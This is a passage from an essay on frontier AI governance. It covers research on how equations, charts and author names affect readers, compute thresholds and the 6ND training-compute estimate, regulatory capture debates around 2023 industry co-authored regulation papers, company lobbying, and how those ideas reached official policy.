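Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, tried to replicate the result for graphs four times, with 623 participants in total. Text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less so. The chart seemed to help people understand how well the drug worked, but probably only very slightly. The replications tested only charts, so the result for formulas still rests on 57 people. Another reason for caution is that Cornell found in 2018 that Wansink had committed academic misconduct in his research, and journals have retracted many of his papers.

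### What expert readers respond to

Mathematics can also put readers off. In *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists* (2012), Tim Fawcett and Andrew Higginson examined 649 papers published in 1998 in three leading journals of ecology and evolution. Papers received 28% fewer citations for each additional equation per page in the main text. The drop came from nontheoretical papers, which cited the equation-heavy work 35% less. Equations in an appendix were not associated with fewer citations.

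This is a correlation, and it may arise partly because papers with many equations have narrower subjects. But if equations deter readers, authors have good reason to put them at the back, as the July 2023 paper does with its technical material.

Famous names appear to have a much larger effect. In *Nobel and novice* (2022), Jürgen Huber and colleagues invited more than 3,300 researchers to referee a finance paper by Vernon Smith, who has a Nobel prize, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher. Some referees saw only Smith's name, some saw only Inoua's and some saw no name.

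| Name on the paper | Referees who recommended rejection |
| --- | --- |
| Vernon Smith | 23% |
| None | 48% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 65% |

The paper was the same each time. The effect isn't directly comparable with Eriksson's ratings, but a chart seems unlikely to cut rejections by half. A well-known name such as Yoshua Bengio's, which is on five of the eight coalition papers discussed earlier, may therefore help a governance paper more than its technical appearance does. Giving some weight to a good track record is reasonable, especially for readers who can't check the work themselves, but these were specialists who had agreed to check it.

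The quality of the writing also affects how experts judge a paper. Feld and colleagues had 30 economists judge papers by doctoral students, some in versions improved by a language editor. The economists rated the edited versions higher and were more likely to accept them for a conference. Clear writing makes an argument easier to follow as well as more impressive, so this result doesn't show that the economists were fooled.

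Studies of peer review in computer science have a similar problem. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) found that papers with more equations tended to get higher scores for contribution, though not for novelty. This may be because equations impress referees or because papers with more equations contribute more.

*Deep Paper Gestalt* (2018) describes software that judged papers only from images of their pages. It could reject half of the bad papers while wrongly rejecting only 0.4% of the good ones. But *PaperScorer* (2026) points out that this evidence doesn't separate visual presentation from clues about the authors and the venue, so it doesn't show that good formatting gets papers accepted.

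AI models can have the same bias, which is a problem for anyone who asks one to assess a technical paper. *QEDBENCH* (2026) tested whether AI judges gave higher scores to mathematical proofs dense with symbols, regardless of whether the proofs were correct. Two models did, but symbol density accounted for less than 3% of the variation in their scores. GPT-5.2 Pro, a stronger model, showed no significant bias.

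### How far the findings apply to officials

None of these experiments tested government officials, used a policy paper about AI, or compared an arXiv-style layout with an ordinary report. The closest comparison of layouts is a trial in an economics registry, *Factors that influence perception of research quality*, which was listed as in development. It planned to show about 5,000 academic economists different versions of a paper's cover page. Some would look as if they were made in Microsoft Word and others in LaTeX, the typesetting program behind most mathematics and machine-learning papers. Even a clear result might not hold for officials, because economists know what LaTeX usually signifies.

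The existing experiments give mixed hints about how officials would respond. Many officials trained in law, economics or politics, and the equation impressed Eriksson's social science and humanities graduates, among others. But officials make decisions that others will examine, and irrelevant neuroscience affected jury verdicts less than it affected how satisfied people felt. I think the evidence supports at most a small effect, more likely to get a paper read than to get its proposals adopted.

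### Mathiness

The experiments used material that was obviously irrelevant to anyone who understood it. In real papers, the mathematics is usually correct and related to the subject, but it may not support the conclusion. The economist Paul Romer called mathematics misused in this way "mathiness" in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015). He argued that good theory closely links words to symbols, and models to things that people can measure. Mathiness leaves those links loose, so an author can prove something about symbols and then make a much bigger claim about the world in words that sound the same.

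Romer accused several prominent economists of doing this to defend positions they held for other reasons. He also worried that if readers often found that checking the mathematics was a waste of effort, they would stop checking, and careful theorists would then get no more credit than careless ones.

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), in which Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt criticize their own field, describes "mathiness" as mathematics that obscures or impresses when it should clarify. One kind is a theorem that makes a paper look authoritative but has little to do with its main claim, which rests on experiments. Another is an argument that switches between the everyday and technical meanings of a word, so readers can't tell which statements the mathematics supports.

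The July 2023 regulation paper has hardly any equations, so it has little room for decorative theorems. Romer's kind of slippage is still possible, because the paper links the computation used in training, which engineers can measure, to a danger that nobody could measure in 2023. The compute threshold is the place to test that link.

### Calculating a model's training compute

A language model contains many adjustable values called parameters. During training, a computer runs the model on pieces of text called tokens and adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. Engineers estimate the total number of operations in training with a simple formula, which takes three steps to derive.

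1. To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by some input and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations per parameter, or 2*N* for a model with *N* parameters.
2. The computer then works backwards from the error in the prediction. It calculates how the error depends on the inputs to each layer, which takes another 2*N*, and how it depends on the parameters themselves, which takes 2*N* more.
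3. Each token therefore requires about 6*N* operations, and training on *D* tokens requires

*C* ≈ 6*ND*.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the figures for Meta's Llama 3 70B, this gives

*C* ≈ 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

The European Union has used a training compute threshold of 10^25 operations, and the United States used 10^26 in 2023. This model's training compute is 63% of the EU threshold and about 6% of the US one. With the same number of parameters, it would reach the EU threshold after training on about 24 trillion tokens and the US threshold after about 238 trillion.

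The same calculation for some other well-known open models gives a sense of the range.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Compared with 10^25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7% |
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 times |

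The last figure matches Meta's published figure, so the approximation is good for models of this kind. Llama 3.1 405B is above one threshold and below the other, and more arithmetic cannot show which threshold is right.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and *N* in the formula should then include only those. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The correct calculation gives 3.3 × 10^24, below both thresholds. Using the full parameter count would give 6.0 × 10^25, well above the lower threshold.

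A rule must also define which computation counts. Developers often train a small model on the output of a larger one, and the formula doesn't show whether the larger model's training should count too. It also leaves out the computation a model uses after training, when it works through a problem at length before answering. Regulators have to settle both points in their definitions, and developers near the threshold will care a great deal about the wording.

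### The appendices of the July 2023 paper

Anderljung and colleagues discuss the threshold in the first of their two appendices. They wanted a definition that developers could apply before training a model, because some of their proposed rules cover development. A compute threshold meets this requirement because developers plan their computing budgets carefully in advance. It is also simple and objective. Models above a high threshold are expensive, so their developers can probably afford to comply.

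The appendix gives 10^26 operations as an example of a level above which a foundation model might have dangerous capabilities. It later suggests exempting models below "(say)" the same level, mainly to protect small companies and academics. The authors calculate only what the computing alone would cost, which they put at nearly $100 million or more. They don't derive the figure of 10^26 from any estimate of danger.

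Their argument for using compute at all relies on the second appendix, which covers scaling laws. They say it demonstrates that compute correlates with the breadth and depth of a model's capabilities, and they infer that compute also correlates with the likelihood of dangerous capabilities. That inference has several steps, each supported by weaker evidence than the last.

The relationship between compute and a model's training loss is well established. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which the appendix cites, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the equation

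*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28.

The predicted loss is about 1.86 for the 70-billion-parameter model above and about 1.82 for one the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The larger model takes six times as much computation, which puts it over the 10^25 line, but its predicted loss is only about 2% lower. Other researchers later corrected the constants, but with either set the curve is smooth at both 10^25 and 10^26.

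The next step, predicting particular abilities from loss, is much less reliable, as Anderljung and colleagues admit. Some tasks show "inverse scaling", in which larger models do worse, although even larger models sometimes reverse the trend. Abilities can also appear to jump suddenly, but critics attribute many of these jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives a model zero until its answer is exactly right, even if its answers have been getting closer.

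The authors reply that all-or-nothing results are often what people care about, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. A smoother measure might predict the jump, but researchers may not know beforehand which measure to use. They ask whether a wrong answer in mathematics is "less wrong" if it is numerically closer to the right one, or if it comes from a single mistaken step. This is a good reply to the critics, but it weakens the case for a compute threshold, because if nobody knows when an ability will appear, nobody can say how much compute it will take.

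In 2023, almost no data supported the last step, from general ability to severe harm. The paper says no rigorous method existed for predicting whether a planned model would be dangerous.

The paper does fairly well by Romer's standard. "Demonstrates" is a strong word for a short summary of other people's work, and a hurried reader could conclude that scaling laws predict danger. But the two appendices together describe the weak steps in the argument accurately. Still, 10^26 is much easier to remember and copy than the paragraphs of doubt around it.

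The authors also foresaw two problems. Better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same compute, so a fixed threshold would miss a growing number of dangerous models each year. They suggest lowering it by a formula, much as American laws adjust sums of money for inflation. Someone could also download a model just below the threshold and train it further, so they suggest minimal requirements for openly releasing models trained with one or two orders of magnitude less compute than the threshold. They don't choose between the two margins. With a threshold of 10^26, the 70-billion-parameter model would be exempt from these requirements if the margin were one order of magnitude, but not if it were two.

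### Hooker's criticism and the case for a filter

Sara Hooker, who wrote the July 2023 paper with 23 others, became the best-known critic of compute thresholds a year later. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and that thresholds as governments have used them will probably fail to reduce risk.

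Hooker's main evidence is that small recent models often outperform much larger old ones. For example, she compares Llama 3 8B with Falcon 180B, an older model that took about five times as much computation to train by the formula above. Better data, better training methods and extra computation at the time of use all improve a model without moving it closer to the threshold. She also objects that governments chose their thresholds without explaining what risk begins there. If governments do use thresholds, she recommends that they adjust them over time, combine compute with other measures and specify which risks they mean to address.

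*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, makes the strongest case for such thresholds. Its first version came out shortly before Hooker's paper. Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a crude proxy for risk. They recommend it as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and say it should not by itself determine what safeguards a developer must adopt. Compute suits that limited purpose because developers know it before training, regulators can check it from outside, it is cheap to measure, and it is hard to reduce without making the model worse. Capability tests are better evidence of danger, but developers can run them only once there is a model to test.

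This answers much of Hooker's criticism. A filter can flag some harmless models as long as the next step is a test and not a ban. It is a weaker answer for dangerous models below the threshold, because a regulator who relies on the filter will never look at them. This problem also grows over time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), from Epoch AI, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 10^25 in a little over two years, though the uncertainty in the estimate allows for anywhere from about 17 months to nearly four years.

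Both sides accept that thresholds need updating, but governments could reasonably raise or lower them. If the purpose is to catch every model above a fixed level of danger, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve, and it will eventually cover many small developers. If the purpose is to watch only the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as companies spend more, and regulation will stop covering older capabilities even if they are still dangerous. Better defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would be a reason to let the threshold rise. A government has to decide how much danger it will tolerate before it can know whether to raise or lower the threshold.

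## AI company staff as co-authors and the charge of regulatory capture

The two best-known 2023 papers had many co-authors who worked for companies that the proposed rules would cover. Critics often call such involvement regulatory capture, meaning that an industry steers regulation to serve itself instead of the public. The charge covers several accusations, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

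The affiliations listed on title pages give a rough measure of how involved the companies were. In the regulation paper by Anderljung and colleagues, eight of the 24 authors list an AI company or its research arm, including three of the six lead authors. A ninth, Yonadav Shavit, lists Harvard but did the work as an independent contractor for OpenAI, according to a footnote. Company staff make up most of the author list on Shevlane and colleagues' paper about testing models.

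| Affiliation | Regulation paper (July 2023) | Testing paper (May 2023) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 4 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 10 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 0 |
| Cohere For AI | 1 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 8 of 24 | 13 of 21 |

Counting the people who co-wrote both papers only once, 19 of the 38 authors had a company affiliation, which is exactly half.

These totals don't show who shaped the text. Two of the three people credited with writing and research on the regulation paper, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, worked at OpenAI. But the two corresponding authors list no company, and Gillian Hadfield, one of the four OpenAI authors, lists the University of Toronto and two research institutes before OpenAI. Title pages also leave out shareholdings, past jobs and informal advice. For example, the regulation paper lists no author affiliated with Anthropic, but its acknowledgements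 thank Jack Clark, who co-wrote the testing paper while at Anthropic.

### What capture is and how to prove it

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and have it designed for their own benefit. In the classic version of this theory, established companies support strict rules, such as licences, because the rules keep new competitors out. Dickinson (2026) draws on the theory in *Law Proofing the Future* to warn against most new laws aimed at particular technologies.

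Later economists widened the idea. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) defines it narrowly as regulated monopolies manipulating the agencies meant to control them, and broadly as special interests influencing any kind of government action. The review also covers models with three levels, such as lawmakers, a regulator and a company. In these models, the regulator knows things about the company that the lawmakers don't, so the company can benefit just by persuading the regulator not to disclose them.

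Capture is much easier to allege than to prove. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that observers often diagnose it without looking closely at the evidence. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney expected the commission that enforced the act to satisfy the public's demand for supervision while supervising the railroads almost only in name. Scholars have repeatedly quoted the letter as proof that the railroads had captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one interested observer expected.

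Their own definition, quoted in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, is more demanding. Capture occurs when regulation, "in law or application", consistently or repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. A critic therefore has to specify what the public interest requires and show that the industry deliberately caused the rules to depart from it.

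Some scholars would accept less evidence of capture. The Regulatory Review's *When the Rule-Makers Are Captured* (2016) reports a panel at which Sidney Shapiro, a law professor, argued that if an agency frequently adopts rules favouring industry, there is at least some reason to infer capture. Carpenter argued on the same panel that capture can be weak or strong. Moss and Carpenter call it strong when regulation harms the public on balance, and weak when it helps the public but less than it could. They suspect that strong capture is far less common.

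By this definition, a preprint could be a means of capture but not an instance of it, because it is neither a law nor the application of one. To show that a preprint was a means of capture, a critic would have to trace its proposals to a law and show that the law served companies at the public's expense. The public interest is also hard to identify in this case. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that researchers could infer it from statutes legislators have passed, but in July 2023 neither the United States nor the European Union had a law on frontier models to compare the proposals with.

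### Motives, competition, agendas and information

The harshest accusation is that the authors knowingly served their employers at the public's expense. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that Shavit helped Jeremy Howard criticise the regulation paper. But Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that capture doesn't require corruption. People can sincerely hold views that suit their employer.

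Critics also say that licensing would protect established companies from competition. This is plausible, because a large company can afford a licence more easily than a small one. But Carpenter and Moss want more than plausibility, and they criticise the economist Kip Viscusi for a similar inference about American rules on cotton dust. Large firms had stopped asking for changes once they complied, and Viscusi presumed they valued the rules as a barrier to newcomers. Inertia or public support could also explain why the rules stayed in place.

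The regulation paper's example threshold would have exempted nearly every newcomer in 2023. Ball argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers to newcomers, but that a threshold set for today's leading models will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Barriers could therefore appear later even if no one wanted them. Howard's objection that licensing would concentrate power also doesn't depend on the authors' motives.

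Companies could also influence which problems governments work on. The regulation paper is about severe harms from future models, and officials who spend a year on those have less time for copyright, working conditions or police use of AI. Anderljung and colleagues did say that governments should urgently address the risks of current systems and that frontier regulation should be only one part of AI policy. Shevlane and colleagues explicitly left out harms that depend heavily on wider social and economic forces, and harms from models that do important jobs badly. These limits are reasonable for a single paper, but they become a problem if most of the proposals that reach officials share them.

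The remaining accusation is that governments depend on companies for information. Shevlane and colleagues wrote that there is "no substitute" for a developer's own evaluations. That was true in 2023, partly because companies chose not to give outside testers more access. The regulation paper also relies on companies for some of its evidence. Anderljung and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a statement by OpenAI to support the point that developers learn what a model can do only after releasing it.

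Company research can mislead even when its findings are accurate. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares two studies involving Meta, Facebook's owner, that used different statistical standards. In a study of whether Facebook improves well-being, Meta's researchers accepted results with a p-value below 0.1. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if there were no effect.) Meta's researchers and their academic partners used a stricter method to study the 2020 US election. They found that people who left the platform were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump, with a p-value of 0.015. After they corrected for the number of outcomes tested, the p-value rose to 0.076, and they reported the effect as not significant. The correction is good practice, but the same result would have counted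 as an effect on voting under the standard used in the well-being study.

Companies can also submit their own preprints to regulators as evidence when commenting on proposed rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines this process.

### What policy experts told Wei and colleagues

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with experts about how companies influence AI policy in the United States. Kevin Wei held the interviews online in January and February 2024, and each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, think tank staff and grantmakers at a foundation. Four interviews were with people at European or British organisations. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

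Wei first asked the interviewees what AI regulation should achieve and what companies wanted from it. He then showed them a table of ways to influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI. Two co-authors independently sorted the answers into categories.

| Channel of influence | Interviews naming it, out of 17 | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Holding workshops on which AI risks matter most |
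| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Claiming that only people who build AI understand it |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

The ranking shows in how many interviews each channel came up, but not how much any channel changed policy. The table may also have prompted interviewees to name channels they wouldn't have thought of themselves. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was not random and that the results may not apply outside the United States.

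Agenda-setting is also the channel that best fits a coalition paper. The former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating the military on its own statistics. A British policy expert worried that technical discussion turns a political question, in which many groups have a stake, into a job for specialists. Neither was discussing a particular preprint, but both described a risk of making policy arguments in a technical format.

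Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two doubted this was happening. One said AI developers had not yet made a commercial success of their products, a reason specific to early 2024. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

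Most interviewees also did not think that industry had captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn readers against concluding that it had. The interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. With so little agreement on what the public interest is, a critic would struggle to show that a policy had departed from it.

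Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are much harsher in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, concluding that companies' influence over regulation and public debate threatens the rule of law. They examined news articles published around large international AI events and identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. This is good evidence that companies try to influence policy in many ways. But to prove capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, the study would also have to show that the resulting rules were worse for the public, and news reports seldom contain enough information for that.

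The charge of capture can itself serve an industry. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies and investors who make it, because weaker regulation would benefit them. Carpenter and Moss observe that people who casually allege capture often want to abolish a regulation or an agency rather than repair it. Dickinson's argument would also limit regulation, since he treats the risk of capture as one reason to make very few new laws about AI.

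### What the proposals would have cost the companies

Critics of the 2023 papers can make a fairly strong case without alleging bad faith. OpenAI employed two of the three main writers of a proposal to regulate OpenAI, and a company doesn't need to tell its staff what to write if it can hire people who already agree with it. The proposal concentrated on future dangers, used some evidence from companies, and recommended outside testing, which OpenAI and Anthropic had already begun to arrange. The former congressional staffer told Wei that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law because they would avoid new costs while their competitors had to catch up.

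The best defence of including company staff as co-authors is that they had knowledge others lacked. In 2023 few people outside the leading companies had tested a frontier model before its release, so a group without company staff might have proposed tests that nobody could run. Wei and colleagues accept that some industry participation is desirable because it gives regulators information and technical expertise. Their support isn't entirely independent, because they partly rely on the July 2023 paper for this point and thank Anderljung for feedback.

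The proposals would also have restricted the authors' own employers first. Shevlane and colleagues, ten of whom worked at Google DeepMind, suggested that developers might eventually need approval from an outside auditor or a regulator before a risky training run. They wanted companies to avoid firm promises to customers and investors about release dates, and raised the possibility of a legally required minimum testing period before release. Those would be expensive concessions for a company racing its rivals. Anderljung and colleagues went further and argued that self-regulation would probably be insufficient. These papers are some evidence against the view that the companies only wanted weak rules.

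This is a good answer to the accusation of bad faith and a decent one to the fear of weak regulation. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about agendas, because a proposal can burden a company and still direct attention away from other problems. The companies also gave up less because of the papers' disclaimers. OpenAI, for example, could benefit from its association with a responsible proposal without having promised to support any of it.

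### How companies responded to binding rules

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, tested that association. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes it as a set of basic documentation and review requirements for the largest AI companies, covering a very narrow class of advanced models. Those requirements were milder than the licences that four OpenAI-affiliated authors had helped propose as an option a year earlier. Much of the technology industry, including OpenAI, fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

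Companies had also tried to narrow the European Union's AI Act. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites OpenAI's lobbying to keep its GPT models out of the act's "high risk" class. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) documents several other cases from company letters and consultation responses.

| Company or group | Measure | Position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | EU AI Act | Lobbied against classifying GPT as high risk |
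| Google | EU AI Act | Asked lawmakers to exempt open-source software |
| Mistral | EU AI Act | Lobbied for an exemption that would cover its own models |
| OpenAI | SB 1047 | Opposed the bill |
| AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and Oracle | SB 1047 | Asked for exceptions for open models |
| Anthropic | SB 1047 | Asked for changes, then judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs |
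| Anthropic | SB 53, a lighter California law of 2025 | Endorsed the bill |

This record counts against the idea that leading companies were simply using regulation to keep competitors out. SB 1047 was aimed at the largest developers, so OpenAI had a reason to support the bill if it wanted to protect them from competition. The record fits the worry of most of Wei's interviewees much better, since companies mostly tried to weaken or escape rules. Wei and colleagues also report that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private, and that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI.

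Anthropic's support for SB 53 shows that companies differ, so "industry" is too broad a category for judging who benefits from a proposal. The table is only a sample of company positions, and a company may oppose a bill because it is badly drafted. Even so, an official who inferred from the four OpenAI affiliations on the July 2023 paper that OpenAI would accept binding rules would have been wrong about the next important bill.

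### Safety research as a reason to wait

Yew and Judge argue that companies can use safety research to hold off regulation. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu's idea that technology can reduce the burden of law by helping a company avoid existing rules or influence future ones. They put open models, evaluations and alignment techniques in the second group. Google, for instance, argued that the EU should exempt open-source software because it was critical to AI innovation. The final act contains an exemption, though it doesn't cover high-risk systems.

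Their argument about evaluations is the most relevant to the 2023 papers. Companies promise to add safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of capability, and describe the tests as rigorous enough to support those promises. But when governments consider binding rules, the same companies say the science of testing is young. OpenAI called risk evaluations "nascent" in 2023 and asked the government to help develop them. In response to SB 1047, Amodei argued that because the field was young, governments should not legislate "too prescriptively, too early".

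Yew and Judge see a loop in which further research makes the tests look more scientific and so strengthens the case for voluntary commitments, while the need for more research remains a reason to postpone the law. They don't claim that the tests are ineffective or that the companies are insincere about safety.

The companies' two positions aren't necessarily contradictory. A test may be good enough to make a developer more careful but too unreliable to be the legal limit for releasing a model. That is a reason to avoid fixed pass marks, but a government could still make binding rules that require companies to run tests, publish the results and let outsiders check them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes this case at length. It lists 15 ways for governments to get better evidence about AI risks and argues that waiting for evidence before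 acting can make that evidence harder to collect.

Anderljung and colleagues also described some of their proposed practices as "nascent" but concluded that governments should start regulating. Their paper is therefore a poor example of what Yew and Judge criticise. Companies could still use its admissions of uncertainty to argue against regulation, as they could with any honest paper about an immature science.

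### Undisclosed ties

Company staff who co-wrote the 2023 papers at least named their employers on the first page. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by 17 researchers who were more cautious about regulation, argued that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that would be hard to reverse. According to Casper and colleagues, the article did not disclose that five of the 17 had ties to for-profit companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies including World Labs, Together AI, Databricks and Anyscale.

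In October 2024, the 17 authors added a note to the article saying that several of them had affiliations beyond the universities listed and that the article gave only their personal views. Casper and colleagues consider the note inadequate because it didn't name the companies. They are right, since a reader would have to look up all 17 people to find the five with company ties. Those ties don't show that the argument was wrong or that the five wrote it to protect their companies. But the omission shows that undisclosed interests aren't limited to people who want more regulation.

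Refereed journals have the same problem, at least in a neighbouring field. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles about social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It looked for authors who had worked for, received funding from, or collaborated with staff at Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the period each journal's disclosure rules cover.

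| Finding | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Articles with a company employee among the authors | 8% |
| Articles in which a reader could find any company tie | 20% |
| Articles with a tie that the authors could have disclosed | 49% |
| Articles declaring no competing interests that had such a tie | 42% |
| Articles with an academic editor who had such a tie | 35% |

The last row covers only the 167 articles with an identifiable academic editor. None of those editors' ties appeared in the published articles. About 30% of the referees who agreed to be named also had recent company ties.

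Collaboration was the most common kind of tie, and many readers would worry less about a joint research project than about a salary. Still, the results suggest that peer review does little to alert readers to these ties. They also suggest that company employees on an author list are only the most visible part of an industry's involvement, since ties of any kind were about six times as common as employee authorship. Policy documents cited the industry-linked articles more often than the independent ones, though Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether better data, company publicity or something else explains this.

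They found that articles on how people share misinformation had more industry ties than expected, while those on how platforms work had fewer. This suggests looking at which questions company-linked authors study, as well as whether their answers are correct, though it doesn't prove that the companies steered researchers away from their products.

### Philanthropic funding

Many governance researchers outside the companies depend on charitable grants. Gifts from supporters of RAND, an American research organisation, paid for the study by Wei and colleagues, but the study's acknowledgements don't name the donors. A foundation that sells no AI isn't part of the regulated industry, so its influence wouldn't count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition. That influence could still move policy away from the public interest, and a critic would need the same kinds of evidence to prove this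 as to prove capture.

Foundation money could influence research in much the same way as company money. Bak-Coleman and colleagues' 2025 essay describes how an industry can choose researchers whose views it likes, fund them, and leave them alone. The researchers remain honest, but they publish more and get promoted faster than colleagues with less convenient views. A foundation worried about AI catastrophe can have this effect on a field, and so can one that distrusts regulation. Foundations don't profit from the rules they favour, and they usually state their aims openly, which makes their intentions easier to establish than a company's. But a sincere donor can still be wrong about how much risk the public should accept.

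Philanthropy and industry also overlap. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and has also funded AI governance research. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI help fund the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to independent researchers working on evaluations and other safety problems. Officials can see from the title page of the July 2023 paper that eight authors list AI companies as their affiliations, but not who funded the organisations that employed the other 16.

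## How the proposals reached laws and official documents

Within about two years of the 2023 papers, governments had taken up three of their ideas: the category "frontier AI", tests for dangerous capabilities, and extra duties for models above a compute threshold. They usually changed or weakened these ideas. Almost no official text included licensing until 2026, when the United States began to control releases without passing a licensing law.

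Whether the papers caused any of this is a separate question. The four kinds of evidence for a link are listed here roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit citation | Somebody involved in the drafting knew the paper | Whether the text would have been different without it |
| Shared wording | The two texts probably have a common source | Which text came first, and whether both copied a third |
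| An author in an official role | The idea had a route into government | Whether the author needed the paper to carry it there |
| Resemblance | The paper could have had an influence | Nearly everything else |

A citation is weaker evidence of a paper's influence than it seems, because officials often decide what to do first and look for references afterwards. A missing citation is even weaker evidence that a paper had no influence, because statutes and executive orders don't have bibliographies. None of the laws, vetoed bills and orders discussed below cites either 2023 paper.

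It is also easy to find preprints that cite government documents. Anderljung and colleagues cite the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act for its proposed AI Office, and a British white paper for its plan to monitor AI risks centrally. Some later laws may therefore resemble their July paper because Anderljung and colleagues had read the drafts.

### "Frontier AI" at the Bletchley Park summit

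The British government made "frontier AI" the subject of its November 2023 summit. Its discussion paper, *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks* (2023), defined the term as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. This definition compares models with each other and drops the July paper's requirement that a model be potentially dangerous.

Eight outside experts commented on a draft of the government's paper. They included Sara Hooker, who had co-written the July preprint; Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who had co-written the May preprint on testing; and Arvind Narayanan, who had argued against licensing that summer. The government said the paper did not represent the reviewers' views, but the drafters were clearly in touch with people who knew the preprints well, and a footnote citing either preprint would add little evidence of that.

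The July paper also shares some wording with the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published a few days before the summit. The government document defines dangerous capabilities as abilities to cause significant harm "due to intentional misuse or accident", and the paper describes harms "resulting from intentional misuse or accident". Two people could write that phrase independently, so it is only modest evidence of borrowing. Both documents also recommend assessing risks before training because a model could leak or be stolen before its release.

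The government weakened the proposal considerably. It left out licensing, presented nine safety practices as options, and said companies were best placed to decide which applied to them. It also stated that its document was not policy.

Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, who both co-wrote the July paper, later adopted the government's definition. *From Principles to Rules*, a chapter they co-wrote, uses a slightly revised version from the 2024 Seoul summit and lists the July paper's definition in a footnote as an alternative. The chapter also analyses the same nine safety practices as the British government, in the same order.

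The government could easily have picked up the word "frontier" without the preprints. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, before the summit papers appeared. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) dates British concern about catastrophic AI risks to around 2012, when progress at companies such as London-based DeepMind began to attract attention. The papers probably helped to make "frontier AI" respectable, but the evidence doesn't show that the government needed them to adopt the term.

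The word "frontier" has since acquired several legal meanings. California defines a frontier model by training compute, while a 2026 US executive order defines one by its performance on a secret cyber test. The EU avoids the word and regulates "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) calls "frontier models" tech jargon with a "sketchy origin story".

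### Dangerous capabilities in Executive Order 14110

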